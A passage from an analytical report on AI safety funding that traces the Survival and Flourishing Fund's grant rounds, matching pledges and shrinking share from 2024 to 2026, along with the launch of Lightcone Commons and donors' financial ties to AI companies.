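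SFF did better at funding what Open Philanthropy would not, giving $5.3 million to the eight groups. Many of its other recipients were also funded by Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy would have covered the cost anyway, SFF's grants to these shared recipients mostly saved Open Philanthropy money. Todd argued that a second funder is valuable even then, because many organisations got around 80 per cent of their money from one donor and could not easily survive losing that donor. That is a good reason to fund shared recipients, but the groups Good Ventures had excluded needed the money more urgently.

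The evidence on independent judgement is mixed. SFF's recommenders disagreed with one another. The Main Track gave nothing to any of the Fairness Track's seven largest recipients, which included a governance laboratory at Brown University and a Berkeley professor's research. A single committee would probably have turned most of them down. In Lightcone's case, however, Habryka said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong worth funding. If he was right, SFF's recommenders and Open Philanthropy's staff broadly agreed, and Lightcone needed a different donor more than it needed an independent assessment.

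Tallinn alone paid for SFF's 2024 round and had the final say on the amounts, so the recommenders were independent only as long as he wanted them to be. An organisation that moved from Open Philanthropy to SFF went from relying on one rich donor to relying on another.

Still, two donors are safer than one if they withdraw for different reasons, and Moskovitz's discomfort with the rationality community did not affect Tallinn. Having two donors gives less protection against a shared financial loss, since both men have stakes in AI companies. Moskovitz hoped that Open Philanthropy would find more donors, which would reduce his power over it. Open Philanthropy reported "a surprising degree of early success" in working with other funders in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*.

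## Larger funders arrive and SFF's share falls (2025–2026)

SFF gave about $29 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly the same as the *Overview*'s figure for 2023. Over those two years, its share of grantmakers' spending fell from 37 per cent to 5 or 6 per cent because Open Philanthropy's AI giving grew several times over and other large funders entered the field. SFF's share fell again in 2026, even though it almost doubled its total that year, mostly with Moskovitz's money.

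### The 2025 round

Tallinn paid for the whole round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give between $10 million and $20 million, but recommended $34.33 million in 88 grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a tally on the EA Forum, puts about $29 million of this, or roughly 85 per cent, under AI and about $2.5 million under biosecurity. The rest went to causes including fertility, longevity and memetics. Some recipients are hard to classify. Lightcone and the forecasting platform Metaculus together received $2.06 million, so counting both as AI rather than neither would raise the AI share by six percentage points.

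Seven recipients with a clear or arguable connection to AI were each due more than $1 million:

| Recipient | Recommended | Part that was a matching pledge |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | none |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $500,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | $22,000 |
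| PIBBSS, a research training programme | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |

SFF's recommendation for MIRI was about 30 times what MIRI had received a year earlier. Nearly all of it came from the three recommenders in the Freedom Track. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, ran MIRI, and SFF's conflict-of-interest rules would have kept them out of the decision.

SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but it directed $13.99 million, 41 per cent of the round. Because the funder's curves determine how much money each recommender controls, this was largely Tallinn's choice. The track's large share also meant that an applicant's prospects depended heavily on three people: Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and one who remained anonymous.

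### Matching pledges

Recipients could collect $9.7 million of the round, or 28 per cent, only if they raised money elsewhere. Under a matching pledge, Tallinn adds a fixed amount for every dollar of outside donations raised before a deadline, up to a limit. Each applicant chose a rate between 25 cents and $4 per outside dollar. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants that accepted a pledge, taking into account the outside money they would have to raise.

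Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, is one example. SFF recommended a $205,000 speculation grant and a pledge to match up to $928,000 in outside donations dollar for dollar, with a deadline of 31 March 2026. Palisade Research (2025) told donors that SFF would double their gifts up to $1,133,000, the sum of the pledge and the grant. The two accounts can both be right, because SFF's total included $880,000 in speculation grants that it would also pay only as matches, and Palisade's may have been one of them. If so, Palisade would receive $2.27 million, including the donations, if it raised the full amount, and nothing from SFF if it raised nothing. In December 2025 it had about seven months of money left.

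SFF wanted the pledges to diversify funding, encourage other donors and make recipients more independent. To claim the $8.83 million in SFF's published list of pledges, 29 organisations needed to raise about $15.4 million. Four of them had chosen the lowest rate and accounted for $9.1 million of that. The Centre for the Governance of AI had to raise $2.8 million to receive $696,000.

How much the pledges diversified an organisation's funding depends on who gave the outside money. The announcement's term, "outside donations", could cover a large grant from Open Philanthropy as well as many small gifts. If the money came from Open Philanthropy, SFF's money would follow Open Philanthropy's judgement. The pledges were also least useful to organisations with few other donors, such as some of the groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. MIRI had a long record of raising money from individuals,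 but a new group without one could win a generous pledge and collect little of it.

### Moskovitz joins the 2026 round

For most of its history, SFF offered applicants an alternative to Moskovitz's money. In the main 2026 round he supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended, or 46 per cent, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's funders last updated on 1 November. Tallinn supplied the other $34.10 million, slightly less than SFF had recommended he give in 2025, so all of SFF's growth since then came from Moskovitz.

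The Freedom Track again exceeded its budget, directing $31.22 million against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The Main Track directed $13.49 million and the Fairness Track $8.02 million. The simulated average recommender accounted for the other $10.40 million.

In this round, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process for SFF, declined to put forward some applications that evaluators had recommended. Ethan Ashkie, its chief executive, admitted that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators". SFC said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. SFF also withdrew a recommendation for John Wentworth's research three days after announcing it, citing his public statements.

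SFC also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It named only four of them, and all four had received SFF grants: FAR AI, CHAI, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for AI Safety. SFC said that the panel had no decision-making power and that SFC's earlier messages had been wrong to say it could approve or veto grants.

The S-process usually favors projects that one recommender loves. Screening by SFC weakens that preference, which matters most for confrontational advocacy, because recommenders are likely to disagree about it. It is unclear how many applicants lost funding this way, or whether Moskovitz's arrival had anything to do with it.

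SFF also opened three themed rounds in 2026, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, with $2 million to $4 million for each. It had not published their results by 1 November. If 85 per cent of the main round went to AI, as in 2025, and none of the themed money did, AI's share of the year's grants would fall to between 71 and 77 per cent, but the amount would still be about $53 million. The new rounds would reduce SFF's role in AI safety only if Tallinn would otherwise have spent that money on AI safety.

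### SFF's share of a much larger field

Manifund's figures, many of them estimates, put SFF's 2026 grants at 3.5 per cent of the listed total:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
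| SFF | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| Six smaller funders | $32M | $93M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |
| SFF's share of grantmakers' spending | 6.2% | 3.5% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund originally expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million across all its 2026 rounds. The midpoint of that range would have been under 2 per cent of the total. Tallinn's $34.10 million alone is 1.8 per cent.

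SFF's 37 per cent share for 2023 was based on only three grantmakers' AI grants. A similar calculation for 2025 gives SFF about 8 per cent, based on its own $29 million, the LTFF's $1.2 million and the $324.3 million in Coefficient's main AI fund. The longer list of funders and looser counting therefore explain only about two points of the 31-point fall.

Coefficient's own figure may also reflect a broader definition of AI safety. The *Overview* found $63.6 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, and a fivefold rise in one year suggests that Coefficient's fund covers some work the *Overview* would have left out. If only half of the $324.3 million met the stricter definition, SFF's 2025 share would be 15 per cent, and growth in Open Philanthropy's giving would still account for more than two thirds of the fall in SFF's share.

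The 2026 figures are less certain because they include money that funders only expect to give. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including biological ones. Its public databases showed $287 million for 2026 by the autumn, and Manifund knew of at least $240 million more that was missing from the databases, most of it a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution. If Coefficient gave nothing beyond that $527 million, SFF's share would be 4.6 per cent. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising AI grants, but it had not published a list of them by November.

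Counting safety work paid for by companies and governments would lower all these shares. NVIDIA has promised $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research, which alone would add $50 million a year to the total.

SFF looks much more important to applicants without connections. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, though it also invites proposals for particular kinds of project. The OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety grants. Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic does not answer most of them. The funders that Manifund marks as open to general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, including $64 million (45 per cent) from SFF.

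Some of the new money is also available through calls for proposals on specific subjects. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, run with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the first application was meant to take less than an hour. The call suited groups of the size SFF usually supports, but only those working on that subject.

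### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to let several donors use a version of the S-process together. His announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, summarizes the method in two rules: each funder pays for what it values most, and funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If Tallinn were giving $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million, a $300,000 project that both wanted would cost Tallinn $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000.

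The rule is meant to end the "donor chicken" that Habryka complained about in 2023, but it can't end it entirely. Funders can see the applications and simulate everyone's grants before committing money, so Moskovitz could notice that Tallinn was backing a project, leave it off his own list and save $100,000. Lightcone Commons acknowledges that the algorithm is imperfect but calls it "good enough".

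Funders may also delegate to evaluators, who receive 2 per cent of the money they direct. Lightcone takes another 3 per cent. On $45 million in grants, Lightcone's fee would be at most $1.35 million, because large funders pay less and it waived the fees for the LTFF. That income could make Lightcone less reliant on SFF's grants.

Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if others also gave $10 million. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, rising to $10 million over the first year if it went well. Two anonymous donors offered more than $5 million between them, and the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund offered about $2 million each. With two small individual gifts, the initial commitments totaled roughly $24 million, enough to meet Tallinn's condition.

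By November the funders had settled on their grants, which Lightcone Commons expected to total about $45 million. Manifold Markets, the prediction market company, said it would receive $275,000. The platform had by then stopped publishing most funders' amounts, so outsiders could not tell who had supplied the additional $20 million or so. EA Funds had closed the LTFF, one of the contributors, in August and started the Transformative AI Fund in its place.

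Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes the platform as a complement to SFF. He had taken part in SFF four times and was now an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, along with Soares (an SFF recommender in 2025) and Habryka (an SFF recommender in 2021). Applicants who fail to get SFF funding can try Lightcone Commons, but some of the same people may read their applications.

Joint funding helps organisations that both Tallinn and Moskovitz want to support. These organisations have fewer separate grantmakers to persuade, and each dollar Moskovitz contributes to a shared project frees a dollar of Tallinn's for something else. Joint funding does less for an organisation that Moskovitz refuses to fund, because the cost-splitting rule never obliges him to pay. That organisation still needs Tallinn or another willing donor, though Lightcone Commons makes such donors easier to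 find. If Moskovitz stopped giving outside Coefficient, SFF would lose almost half of its 2026 money and Lightcone Commons would lose one of its main initial funders.

### Financial ties to AI companies

A funder with a large stake in an AI company may be reluctant to pay for work that would reduce the company's value. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case because it owns a large part of OpenAI. Anthropic's employees are another likely source of money. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) put the next wave of safety funding at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock market listings. Her figure is more than 20 times everything Manifund expects its listed funders to give in 2026, so it is better read as a guess about potential wealth than as a forecast of grants. But even a small fraction of it would make SFF a minor funder.

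Coefficient has tried to reduce the conflict. In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures would, by default, give the Against Malaria Foundation all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. This separates Coefficient's policy grants from the value of its new investments, but not from any stakes Moskovitz holds personally. Tallinn also has investments in AI companies, so a recipient that moves from Coefficient to SFF still faces this kind of conflict. Astralis goes further than either, taking no money from major AI companies or their employees.

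The same investments create a shared financial risk. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, published in November 2026, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were both heavily exposed to AI. One commenter on a draft reported a 10 per cent estimate from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen drafted the questions in October, and Anthropic listed its shares before they were published.

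Chen only suspected this and did not document either man's holdings. If the suspicion is right, SFF gives less protection than it did when Tallinn's giving followed the price of ether. A crash in AI shares could now reduce both men's fortunes at once, along with gifts from employees at AI companies. Another of Chen's commenters thought this might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. But an organisation with seven months of money could close before anyone knew whether progress had stopped or only paused.

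### Paying for limits on AI

Tallinn's stated priorities include unusually direct restrictions on the industry, such as certification of data centres, speed limits on development, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to fund beneficial uses of AI, such as assisting human intelligence and healthcare. The OpenAI Foundation's AI safety priorities are biological and cyber defences, the safety of models, and AI's effects on young people, none of which requires a company to build less powerful systems or to build them more slowly.

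SFF's 2025 grants partly reflected Tallinn's aims. About $5.1 million, or 15 per cent of the round, was due to go to six groups that try to influence AI policy: the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project, the youth-founded campaign group Encode, the legal advocacy group LASST, and MIRI, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The figure is rough because these groups also do other work, and some groups outside the six, such as Palisade, also try to influence policy. In 2026 Tallinn went beyond ordinary grants and promised at least $5 million towards a prize for rival AI companies that agree to independently supervised inspections of each other's security. He would also give another $5 million to match other funders at one dollar for every two, which could bring the prize to $20 million.

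Advocates of limits have other potential sources of funding, however. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, are both evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Astralis is considering work on oversight of AI companies. In September 2026, the technology investor Jan Beckers launched a German fund with €50 million over three to seven years, which supports work on international agreements and how to verify them. SFF has become a less certain source now that SFC screens out work it considers inflammatory and nearly half the money comes from a donor who has been uneasy about what he might be blamed for.

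Most of the alternatives are new, and Beckers' fund expects to give only about $10 million in 2026. Lightcone Commons relies on Tallinn for a large part of its initial funding, so a campaign that switched to it from SFF might still get most of its money from him.
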